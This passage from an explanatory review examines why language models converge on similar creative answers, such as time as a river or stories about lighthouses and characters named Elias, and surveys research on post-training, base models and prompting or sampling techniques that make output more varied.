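Each round keeps only what the caption mentions. If the first picture shows a clockmaker with a fox asleep on the workbench and the caption leaves out the fox, the fox is lost for good, and the image generator fills the space with something common. A familiar scene such as a lighthouse survives because it is easy to describe and redraw. People passing drawings and descriptions along a chain would lose details too, so the experiment doesn't show whether models do this more than people. Also, nobody in these loops looked at each picture and corrected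 it, as most users do.

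## Why do models keep returning to the same answers?

Companies train their models separately, yet most models compare time to a river when asked about it. Post-training may push each model towards safe, familiar answers. The base model may already tend towards certain answers, and post-training may only make that tendency more visible. Companies may also use the same training data and even train on one another's output. All three explanations could be true, and there is some evidence for each.

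### How ratings favour the typical answer

In instruction tuning, developers usually give the model one good answer to each request. A model trained on a single metaphor for time has no way to learn that twenty others would have worked just as well.

Preference ratings may push models toward the same answers even more strongly. People who compare two answers tend to pick the more familiar one, a habit that Jiayi Zhang and colleagues named typicality bias in 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to the data, because even a perfect training method would learn the raters' preference for familiar answers.

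A little arithmetic shows how a mild taste can have a large effect. One common form of preference training rewards the model for highly rated answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The best balance between the two is

new p(answer) ∝ old p(answer) × exp(rating ÷ β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and β is the strength of the penalty. If raters like every metaphor equally, the model keeps its old mix. Now suppose they also give a bonus for familiarity, equal to *a* × ln(old p). The formula becomes

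new p(answer) ∝ old p(answer)^(1 + a/β)

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50 per cent of its answers, a thief in 30 per cent and a weaver in 20 per cent. If *a* is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the shares become 78, 17 and 5 per cent. Cutting the temperature to a third would have the same effect if temperature applied to whole answers instead of single words.

Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters, and it can exaggerate their quirks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of answers that reward models tend to favour. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models rewarded features that people slightly disliked.

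### Base models against assistants

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four assistants built from it. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The assistants strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. In a game of hide and seek against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities, the larger base model escaped in 75.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 31 to 53 per cent for the assistants of the same size. Hiding at random would have worked about 85 per cent of the time.

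West and Potts then had people compare four-line poems by the base model and two of the assistants on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This directly supports typicality bias, because training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems. The test was small, though, with only five poems per model on each topic, and the base model's poems also tended to be the least preferred.

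Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had models play many different people, who named the colour they associated with a word or judged which two animals or politicians were most alike. No model varied as much as real people did on the colour task, and models with preference training generally varied less than similar models without it. The study does not show that base models are more varied, though it is often cited as evidence of this. Nearly all the models without preference training had already been through instruction tuning, and the researchers left out the one true base model because it gave so many unusable answers. The results therefore show that preference training narrows output further, at least in the small models of 2023 and 2024.

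The narrowing can be extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose evenly at random gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. On some prompts, the top option's raw score was more than 14 above its rival's. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one in its favour. Doubling the temperature halves the gap, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

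### Where does the variety go?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish each intermediate version. They collected 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks, from sums to stories, and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The developers had made three lines of models from one base:

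| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reward training only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think lost the most variety when it learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models. Instruct started from that narrowed version of Think and then trained on answers from several sources, which typically restored 40 per cent of the lost variety. Preference training then removed much of the restored variety. Rewarding checkable answers caused little loss by itself. Stopping Think from writing out its reasoning did not bring the variety back, so the reasoning format did not cause the loss.

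Some of the lost variety was only variety in wrong answers. For example, a base model that gets a sum wrong in five different ways scores well for variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, about 38 per cent of the fall in variety remained on a programming task and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

For stories, which have no correct answer, there was a clear trade-off between variety and judged quality. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished assistants, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. The Think model's stories were more alike in content than the base model's but more varied in wording,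 which may be one reason a person reading a single story does not notice the problem.

### Are the favourites already in the base model?

A later study co-written by West partly revises the conclusions drawn from the random numbers and poems. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that base models learn their favourite answers during initial training, and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. The earlier work hinted at this, since 7 was also the base model's most common number, though by a much smaller margin.

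They tested four models from two open families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on the 100 open-ended questions from the Hivemind study. After instruction tuning alone, the average similarity between a model's answers was already between 0.71 and 0.81. Later stages raised it by 0.04 or less in the OLMo models and by 0.08 to 0.10 in the Tülu models. Nearly all of the Tülu increase came during preference training, and in the smaller Tülu model it cut the average distance between answers by a third. That model started at 0.71, which is about the similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers with different ideas. Later stages therefore matter more than the paper's summary suggests, at least for Tülu.

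This comparison included no base model, so Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned one themselves. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 950 ordinary examples of requests and answers, none about metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]", but left out the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The added metaphors could teach the model what a metaphor should look like, but not what to compare those five topics to.

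The model still tended to compare time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39 per cent of the 100 answers. Answers about hope varied the most.

Next they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers, depending on the topic. An image that had ranked sixth reached only 1 to 12 per cent. They also trained the model on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", with a cupcake for nostalgia and ice cream for hope. The model used none of these images when asked, even though it had gone through the whole training set 14 times. Time was still a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

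Instruction tuning can introduce a favourite as well as amplify one, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify. In their own follow-up, the model learned the food metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training set. Those repetitions made up under 1 per cent of roughly a thousand examples, and commercial training sets hold millions, with plenty of room for repetition. The experiment does show that the model learned a familiar image far more easily than a strange one.

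They also tested base models with no further training. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, made the answers much more alike:

| Most common image after the assistant-style opening | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
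| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Giving the model three example metaphors had a similar effect if they were clichés. When the examples were well-worn comparisons, such as a rollercoaster, 99 per cent of Llama's metaphors for time were a river or a thief. When the examples were less usual, such as a kettle, the river and the thief fell to 29 per cent, and the rest were spread over 26 other images.

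So the base model can produce the river and many alternatives, and the text before the answer affects which it produces. That makes the disagreement with West and Potts smaller than it looks. Post-training could narrow output by keeping the model in the polite assistant's register, where the clichés are strongest. But it can also change which cliché the model favours. For language, the base Llama favoured a bridge, and the version that Fortier and colleagues trained favoured a map.

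The evidence comes from small models tested on one task and five topics. Fortier and colleagues did not search the base models' training data, where assistant-style text from chatbots may be common. They suggest such text as one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. If so, some of what seems to originate in a base model may have come from earlier assistants.

### Elias and the lighthouse

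Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, investigated why models so often write about lighthouses and characters called Elias. They collected 20,000 stories by giving short prompts such as "Write a story" to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

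These words are rare in what people write. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. It was also rare in OLMo's web data and more common in the stories used for its post-training, at 53 times per million words, but the models used it 2,428 times per million. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words.

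A small amount of data thus seems to have had a very large influence. The share of stories with these words rose from 3 per cent in the instruction-tuning data to 8 per cent in the preference data and 11 per cent in the reward stage. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but did not test, that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, leaves the gentle lighthouse tales as the safe choice.

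"Elara", another of the 11 words, is a problem for the idea that post-training only amplifies what is already in the base model. It appears about once per million words in the web fiction that OLMo learned from, but 108 times per million in the stories used for its post-training. Fortier and colleagues could reply that a base model's preferences do not simply follow word counts, as their own preliminary check found. Generating stories with OLMo's base model would help settle the question, but Hamilton and Mimno tested only finished assistants.

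It is harder to say whether shared data explains why models from different companies are alike. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably used similar preference data, but only OLMo's is open to inspection. There is firmer evidence that OLMo learned from other models. Its reasoning version learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, its direct version learned from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and most of its post-training stories come from collections based on people's chats with ChatGPT. A model trained this way could easily pick up the habits of the models it learned from. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much Claude, Gemini or GPT also learned from other models.

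### Why fluent stories are predictable

If post-training caused all the sameness, base models should write sentences as surprising as people's. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested 28 open models on about 9,100 sentences from short stories in *The New Yorker* and 23,000 from stories that skilled writers wrote in workshops, excluding stories longer than 4,096 tokens. Each model read a story up to a given sentence and wrote its own next sentence, the same length as the author's. The model then scored both sentences by their average surprise per token, −ln *p*.

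The human authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models' own. The ratio was between 2.1 and 2.3 for base models, and post-training usually raised it. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, it rose from 2.2 to 3.9. But it hardly changed in Llama 3.1 or Mistral Small, so post-training does not always have this effect.

These ratios exaggerate the gap, because a model assigns high probability to its own word choices. When Sui had a separate model score sentences by four of the assistants, the ratio shrank to between 1.02 and 1.16, so it would be wrong to say that writers are several times less predictable than AI.

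A measure that held up better compares how likely a sentence is after the story so far with how likely it is alone. With the separate scorer, the preceding text made each token of a *New Yorker* author's sentence about 3.7 times as likely, and each token of an assistant's sentence 5.6 to 6.9 times as likely. The models wrote what the story had already led a reader to expect. In one of Sui's examples, the author's next sentence brings a twist and the model's is a stock quotation. In a further test, this gap was about a quarter wider for creative writing than for news and student essays.

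A model that predicted authors perfectly would write their unlikely sentences as often as they do, so drawing words by their probabilities can't be the whole reason models return to the same answers. The gap in base models means they don't accurately predict what a good author will do next. One likely reason is that an author can know the narrator is lying long before the page shows it, and choose sentences to suit, while the model can only predict from what is on the page.

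More surprise would not necessarily make the stories better. Sui found that surprising sentences got slightly higher marks from a program that imitates expert judges, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so surprise accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in marks. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which quality was lower for both very likely and very unlikely text.

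### Training for variety

Developers could make answers more varied by changing what they reward in training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews several such methods. Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues, chooses its training pairs by rarity as well as quality. Suppose a model writes 16 metaphors for time, and 14 compare it to a river, one makes a good comparison with a kettle and one is nonsense. Ordinary preference training would probably reward the best river metaphor. A method that looks for rare answers of sufficient quality would reward the kettle metaphor and rule out the nonsense. Ismayilzada and colleagues instead add scores for novelty and surprise to the preference training.

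A narrower method trains the model away from particular overused phrases. Paech and colleagues, who developed it, report that it was about 90 per cent effective at suppressing them and reduced quality by less than 1 per cent. It works only on phrases that somebody has already listed.

Ordinary users of a commercial assistant cannot apply any of these methods, because they all need access to the model's internal numbers and developers have to repeat the training for each new version. Deshpande and colleagues found that common diversity scores favour short texts, so a model rewarded on them might learn to write shorter texts instead of more inventive ones.

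Rewarding variety could also do damage outside creative work. Dhingra points out that a change made for one purpose can harm another, and a model that has learned to favor unusual answers may give one when someone asks about a drug interaction. Sui proposes reward models that treat fiction differently from factual questions, but has not built one.

Broader training data may be a cheaper remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied instruction examples would help much, because their model ignored the one odd example, the sandwich. Yet Olmo regained a good part of its variety when it trained on answers from more sources. Both results could hold if a single odd example has no effect but a broad change in the data does. Fortier and colleagues say they did not test a broad change.

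The hardest part is measuring quality. A method that rewards rare but good answers usually uses a reward model to identify the good ones. If that model favors the same answers as West and Potts's raters, it will reject some of the most original ones before the reward for rarity applies.

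## Which prompts and settings make the output more original?

The same base model can write a cliché or a fresh image, depending partly on the text that comes before its answer. Many users try to exploit this, and forums and guides offer advice on how. Some ask the model to be original or tell it to avoid clichés and stock phrases. Others have it play a celebrated poet, ask for twenty ideas and throw away the first few, or paste in their own notes or some random words. More technical users raise the temperature or use a base model. Image generators such as Midjourney have settings that make the pictures in a batch vary more.

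Some common prompting advice is meant to make answers fit the user, not to make them more original. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompting for ordinary users, recommends adding detail, setting constraints, assigning a persona and refining the answer over several rounds. For example, someone planning a trip to Paris might ask the model to act as a travel guide and add that they like travelling in the off-season. The answer should suit that traveller better, but others who like the off-season may get the same one.

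### More varied, more novel or better?

A prompt can make a model's answers more varied, more novel or better, and one kind of improvement doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for a metaphor about time for a wedding speech. If it gives familiar metaphors such as a river, a thief, a weaver and a candle, the answers are varied but not novel. If it compares time to a borrowed coat in all ten answers, they are novel but not varied. A different prompt might bring back the river in a sentence that the guests will remember, which is better but neither varied nor novel.

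Software can score variety and novelty, usually by comparing the output with answers to a plain prompt. Quality needs a judge, and many studies either don't measure it or use another language model as the judge. The speaker needs only one good line, while an advertising agency preparing options for a client needs variety.

### Turning up the temperature

Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing the raw scores by the temperature *T* has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1.5, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The effective number of choices rises from 1.8 to 2.3, but the first word is still the most likely.

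A real vocabulary also has a long tail of unsuitable words. Suppose the three good words share 99 per cent of the probability and 10,000 bad ones share the other 1 per cent equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the bad words would get 44 per cent. Real tails are rarely this flat, but the example shows how a modest increase in temperature can turn good text into nonsense.

In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) had six models play American college students and give their impressions of five cities, then compared the answers with those of 173 real students. At temperatures of about 1.6 and above, some of the models' answers drifted into strange symbols and fragments of other languages. This usually affected fewer than 5 per cent of the OpenAI models' answers.

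Higher temperatures did make the vocabulary more varied. The researchers' equations imply that going from 1.0 to 1.8 raised the effective number of words by about 60 per cent. But they found that much of the variety in Gemini's answers at 1.8 came from compound adjectives such as "gumbo-scented" and "wallet-emptying", while the topics were much the same as the students'.

Studies that score creativity directly find that temperature has small or inconsistent effects. *Recipes for Creativity* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and found one significant difference, lower originality at 0.5 than at 1.5. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) also associates a low temperature, 0.4, with more conservative output. Lowering the temperature may therefore reduce originality somewhat, but raising it above the usual 1.0 seems to add little.

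Results also differ between models. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) collected 500 answers per model at each of up to three temperatures. Novelty rose with temperature in some model families and fell in others. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that maximum settings raised the scores of two models and lowered the scores of two others.

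The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Temperature acts on one word at a time, so it should help most when the answer is a list of words. GPT-4 did best on one such task, the Divergent Association Task, at a high temperature. A story's plot depends on a few early decisions, and a model may give one option a much higher probability at each, so raising the temperature may change the plot less. In an early experiment for *CreativityPrism* (2025), a higher temperature had little effect on short-story scores but slightly raised scores on the Creativity Index, which rewards unfamiliar wording.

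### Cutting off the top or the bottom

Other settings remove some words before the program picks one. Top-p keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, it would keep the first two words in the example and drop the third. Min-p drops every word whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top word's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off would be 0.08, so it would also drop the third word. Both settings protect against nonsense, but neither lowers the top word's probability.

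*XTC* (2026) tests a method that removes the likeliest words instead. If two or more words have probabilities above a threshold, it removes all of them except the least likely. With a threshold of 0.1, it would remove the first word in the example, and the other two would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The method relies on the second choice being good enough, which is more likely for a metaphor than for a date.

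In a test of Google's Gemma 3 on 24 creative prompts, XTC scored best on six measures of diversity and repetition. Its answers used a wider range of word pairs than ordinary sampling on every prompt, while top-p reduced the range. Several of these measures count repeated wording, so they are weaker evidence of new ideas. There is some evidence beyond word counts for ESamp, a method described in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026). Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared sets of 16 continuations of book passages and ranked ESamp's as the most diverse, with quality close to that of ordinary sampling.

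The evidence that min-p increases diversity is weak. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. So the Hivemind study, which found that answers were still much alike with min-p, tested a method that may not increase variety at all.

Most users of chat apps can't change any of these settings. Programmers can set the temperature for many models, but some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, do not support it.

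### Telling the model to be original

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a prompt could do what min-p had not. They started with a plain request for a metaphor about each of 12 topics, such as time, love and the internet, and wrote five alternatives. The first added the word "creative". The second asked for something original and memorable without clichés. The third told the model to draw on an unexpected domain, and the fourth told it to act as a poet known for startling images. The fifth told it to think of the metaphor most language models would write, then choose a different approach. Each of 15 models answered each alternative 50 times per topic, which gave 45,000 answers to the reworded prompts.

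The researchers measured the spread of the answers with effective rank, which applies the formula for the effective number of ideas to directions in embedding space. If answers differ equally along 20 directions, the effective rank is 20. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 for a typical single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all 15 models pooled. The poet prompt also produced the shortest answers, so extra length does not explain the gain.

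The number of ideas changed much less. A language model labelled the main idea of each answer, and the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 0.48 with the plain prompt to about 0.35 with the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also rose, from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45. The prompts worked better than the count of ideas suggests if those answers contained rare images, and worse if they were muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so it is unclear which is true.

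*IDEAFix* tested 25 prompts on five models with 81 design problems, from irrigation systems to buying a train ticket online. Most of the prompts followed methods people use to escape obvious ideas. These included TRIZ, a systematic approach to solving engineering problems, and SCAMPER, a checklist for substituting, combining or adapting parts of an existing product. Four prompts were designed for language models, and two were plain controls.

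Every method produced more novel ideas than the controls did, but some of the simplest instructions worked best. One asked for "wild, futuristic, or playful directions" beyond the obvious answers. A brainstorming prompt and two prompts designed for models scored highest overall on novelty, and TRIZ was the only elaborate method that came close. The researchers think that inviting strange ideas matters more than the steps of a method. A person may need SCAMPER's checklist to think of combining two products, but a model has already read about many such combinations.

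*IDEAFix* scored an idea's novelty by its distance from the ideas that the control prompts had produced. Nobody rated whether the ideas would work, so an absurd one could score very well. Even with the best prompts, the five models' ideas stayed within one shared region. A user who adds "be wild" may get an idea that differs from the assistant's first answer but is still similar to what other users receive.

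### How much depends on the prompt?

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compared the effect of the prompt with the effects of the model and of luck. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle with ten different prompts, 100 times each. A program scored every idea for originality from 1 to 5, and each list got the average score of its ideas. The researchers then split the differences between lists into parts:

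score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the prompt + effect of that particular pairing + chance

| Source of the differences between lists | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Chance | 11% | 34% |

Choosing a good prompt mattered nearly as much for originality as choosing a good model. The relative importance of the two would change with a different set of prompts. Four of the ten prompts differed from the plain request only in small ways, such as a change of word order or some typing errors, and hardly affected originality.

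Three prompts raised originality scores. One called the model the most creative person on the planet, another told it to think across areas such as art, survival and science fiction, and the third told it to avoid generic ideas and vary its themes. Giving an example of a good answer did not help significantly, and neither did asking the model to think step by step. Longer ideas tended to score higher, so part of any gain may reflect length.

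The persona worked much better on some models than on others. Grok 4.1 ranked first with it but as low as eleventh with another prompt. Gemma 3 improved greatly with the persona, while Llama 3.3 hardly improved. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second with every prompt, so the choice of prompt mattered less for its users.

Chance affects a single idea more than the figure of 11 per cent suggests, because the average list had about 48 ideas and averaging their scores evens out most of the luck. Haase and colleagues suggest that when a user dislikes an answer, running the same prompt again may work as well as rewriting it.

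An instruction can also reduce variety by accident. When one prompt banned titles and colons, the models stopped using their usual layouts and repeated identical phrases. Common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared more than 100 times in exactly the same words.

### Adding notes, examples or random words

*IDEAFix* also tested how adding an adjective to a prompt changes the ideas. The researchers wrote six extra versions of each design problem, using one positive and one negative adjective that was traditional for the subject, two that were unusual and two that were surprising. Surprising adjectives, especially negative ones, gave the most novel ideas, but the ideas within each list were more alike, probably because they all had to fit the same odd word. A user who wants both novelty and variety could therefore change the word with each request.

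A meaningful word is a better choice in a prompt than a string of random characters. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, random strings helped the models only after special training.

France and Albinsson compared a prompt that asked for creative answers drawn from the whole range of possibilities with the same prompt plus ten of the real students' answers. Both made the models' vocabulary much more varied than a basic request did. The effective number of different words roughly doubled without the examples and rose by about three quarters with them. The examples also kept the answers short, like the students' own. Answers were only about two words longer than with the basic request when the prompt included examples, compared with about 13 words longer when it didn't.

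So examples narrow the output a little but bring it closer to the material supplied, which is useful when that material is the user's own and unusual. Clichéd examples would make the output less original, as Fortier and colleagues found when they gave base models well-worn metaphors. Personal notes can also supply facts that the model could not have guessed, such as how the wedding couple met.

### Asking for several answers at once

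Asking repeatedly is the simplest way to get more ideas, but it can be slow. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, about 85 per cent of the answers that settled on one metaphor for time used a river. If each attempt had that chance of producing a river, ten attempts would all produce rivers about 20 per cent of the time.

Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one avoids some of this waste. Wadhwa and colleagues found that this gave more distinctive answers on the CREATE test than independent attempts, although independent attempts earned the highest total score. Discarding only the first answer may achieve little, because Parikh's census showed that models also tend to agree on the second.

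A user can also ask for a list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose asking for several answers together with the probability of each. A prompt of this kind might read:

> Write five 100-word stories about a bear. Beside each one, put the probability that you would have written it. Choose the five at random from all the stories you could write.

The user then picks one of the five, at random or by taste. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes two other versions, one in which the model reasons before listing its answers and one that runs over several rounds of conversation. To get rarer answers, a user can ask that each have a probability below 0.10. VentureBeat recommends this version for models that refuse the original wording.

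Verbalized sampling relies on the fact that assistants can often describe a range of answers that they cannot produce by answering one at a time. Asking for a list also limits repetition. If all five metaphors in a list differ, only one can be the river, however strongly the model favours it. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and that diversity increased more in more capable models.

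*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) concludes that verbalized sampling, which asks for a probability with each answer, is about as good as asking for all the answers in one plain list, or worse. On simple questions with many possible answers, plain lists of up to 100 answers covered about 92 per cent of the possibilities for a small Llama model and 93 per cent for GPT-4o. Verbalized sampling in its original form covered 89 and 78 per cent.

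That comparison is not quite fair, because the original form puts the instruction in the system prompt, while the request for a plain list was in the user's message. When the researchers put both in the same place, verbalized sampling did better in three of four comparisons, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and worse by 6 points in the fourth. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list.

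The bigger concern with verbalized sampling is quality. It produced few valid answers on CREATE, so it suits someone who wants raw ideas and is willing to discard most of them.

### A different system prompt each time

Using the same persona every time, such as a startling poet, can also make answers repetitive. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) instead prepare ten system prompts, and the program picks one at random for each answer.

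A method called SEPO builds a set of prompts one at a time. A language model writes candidate prompts and revises the promising ones. SEPO rejects any candidate whose answers fall below a quality threshold. It then compares the writing each remaining candidate produces with the writing from the default prompt and from each prompt already in the set, and the smallest difference is the candidate's score. Suppose candidate A differs from the default by 0.5 but from a poet prompt already in the set by only 0.1, while candidate B differs from both by 0.3. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.3, so SEPO adds B. Comparing candidates only with the default would have favored A, even though it makes the model write much as the poet prompt does.

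Chen and colleagues compared SEPO with simpler methods on three small open models and four sets of tasks, from open questions to mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Min-p | 3.75 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Asking again for a different answer | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
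| Ten system prompts, no selection | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten system prompts chosen by SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Novelty here means distance from the model's ordinary answers, so ordinary sampling scores lowest almost by definition. Verbalized sampling produced the answers farthest from the ordinary ones, but its quality score fell below 3, the level the researchers set for a competent answer that sticks to the task. The three models were small, and Zhang and colleagues had found that weaker models benefit less from verbalized sampling.

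The fifth row is the most useful for ordinary users. A language model wrote its ten prompts at once from a few sample tasks, without testing or revising them. They gave about two thirds of SEPO's gain in diversity and nearly nine tenths of its gain in novelty, with a smaller loss of quality. Anyone could ask an assistant for ten very different sets of instructions and use a new one for each request. People have not yet rated the results of either method, and the researchers say human studies are needed.

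The prompts that SEPO found for a model with 1.7 billion parameters also made the answers of two much larger models from the same family more diverse. On the Hivemind questions, diversity rose by 2.62 points on one and 1.28 on the other, while quality fell by 0.45 and 0.11 respectively.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a new primer for each request, a short text that guides a second model's answer. The training rewards a primer only if the answers it leads to are good, unlike the second model's usual ones and different from one another. The second model does not change. The researchers argue that rewarding particular answers makes them more common and so less novel.

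With primers, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers from Qwen3-8B to each prompt were novel, good and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 for the better of two methods that trained the answering model directly. Primers trained only with Qwen3-8B also worked on four commercial models, producing 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with slightly higher quality. This is the best result so far for variety without a loss of quality, though software judged the answers and a user would need the trained model to repeat it.

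Changing the language a model reasons in also varies its approach. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers collected from reasoning in several languages were more diverse and covered a broader range of cultural knowledge.

### Going back to a base model

West and Potts's raters found a base model's short poems the most original but tended to like them least. A base model continues the text it is given, so the opening lines of a poem in a small literary magazine are likely to work better than "Please write a poem". *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that common ways of laying out prompts for assistants may themselves suppress variety. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that a cheerful assistant-style opening brought out clichés even in base models.

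*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method for open models that puts some layers of the original base model back into the finished assistant and leaves the rest unchanged. On open-ended questions, this made answers more diverse and kept most of them correct. The advantage remained with verbalized sampling, so the two methods can be combined. Restoring layers requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their main models.

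Variety settings in image tools make the pictures within one batch differ from one another, but even four sharply different pictures can all be ones that other users get. Choosing among the pictures can do more for originality, as when Bennett Miller kept twenty out of more than a hundred thousand.

### What can a user expect?

Most of this evidence comes from software or from other language models acting as judges, so the last column of the table is the least certain.

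| Technique | More varied? | More novel? | Better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the temperature | Mostly in wording | Little above 1.0 | No clear gain, and nonsense if too high |
| Asking for originality, banning clichés | Yes in wording, less in ideas | Yes, compared with the usual answer | Little tested |
| Assigning a creative persona | Yes in wording, less in ideas | Yes, but only on some models | Little tested |
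| Adding a surprising word | No, unless the word changes each time | Yes | Little tested |
| Adding personal notes or examples | Depends on the material | Yes, if the material is unusual | Often a closer fit |
| Asking again for something different | Yes | Yes | Somewhat worse |
| Verbalized sampling | Yes | Yes, strongly | Often worse |
| Rotating system prompts | Yes, strongly | Yes, strongly | Slightly worse |
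| Using a base model | Yes | Probably | Less polished |

The person writing the wedding speech would do best to give the assistant some notes about the couple, tell it not to use the river, ask for a long list and choose from it. The agency should change its instructions between requests, because even a clever prompt will soon lead to the same few ideas if it is used fifty times. Neither can tell from the answers alone whether other people are getting the same ideas from their assistants.

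## Does AI help make different people's work more alike in experiments?

Even if models give very similar answers, people's work may not become more alike, because a person can reject an assistant's stock idea, rework it or build something odd on top of it. To test this, researchers have some people work with AI and others work alone, then compare how much the results vary within each group. Most researchers assign the AI at random, so a difference is likely to come from the tool and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it.

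### Eight-sentence adventures

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested whether story ideas from GPT-4 make writers' stories more alike. They recruited people in Britain through Prolific, without regard to writing skill, and asked each for a story of exactly eight sentences, for readers aged about 15 to 24, about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some of the 293 writers worked alone, some could click a button to get one idea from GPT-4, and some could click it up to five times. Each click sent the model the same request for a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Writers could not reword the request or paste the idea into their story. About 88 per cent of those who had the button used it.

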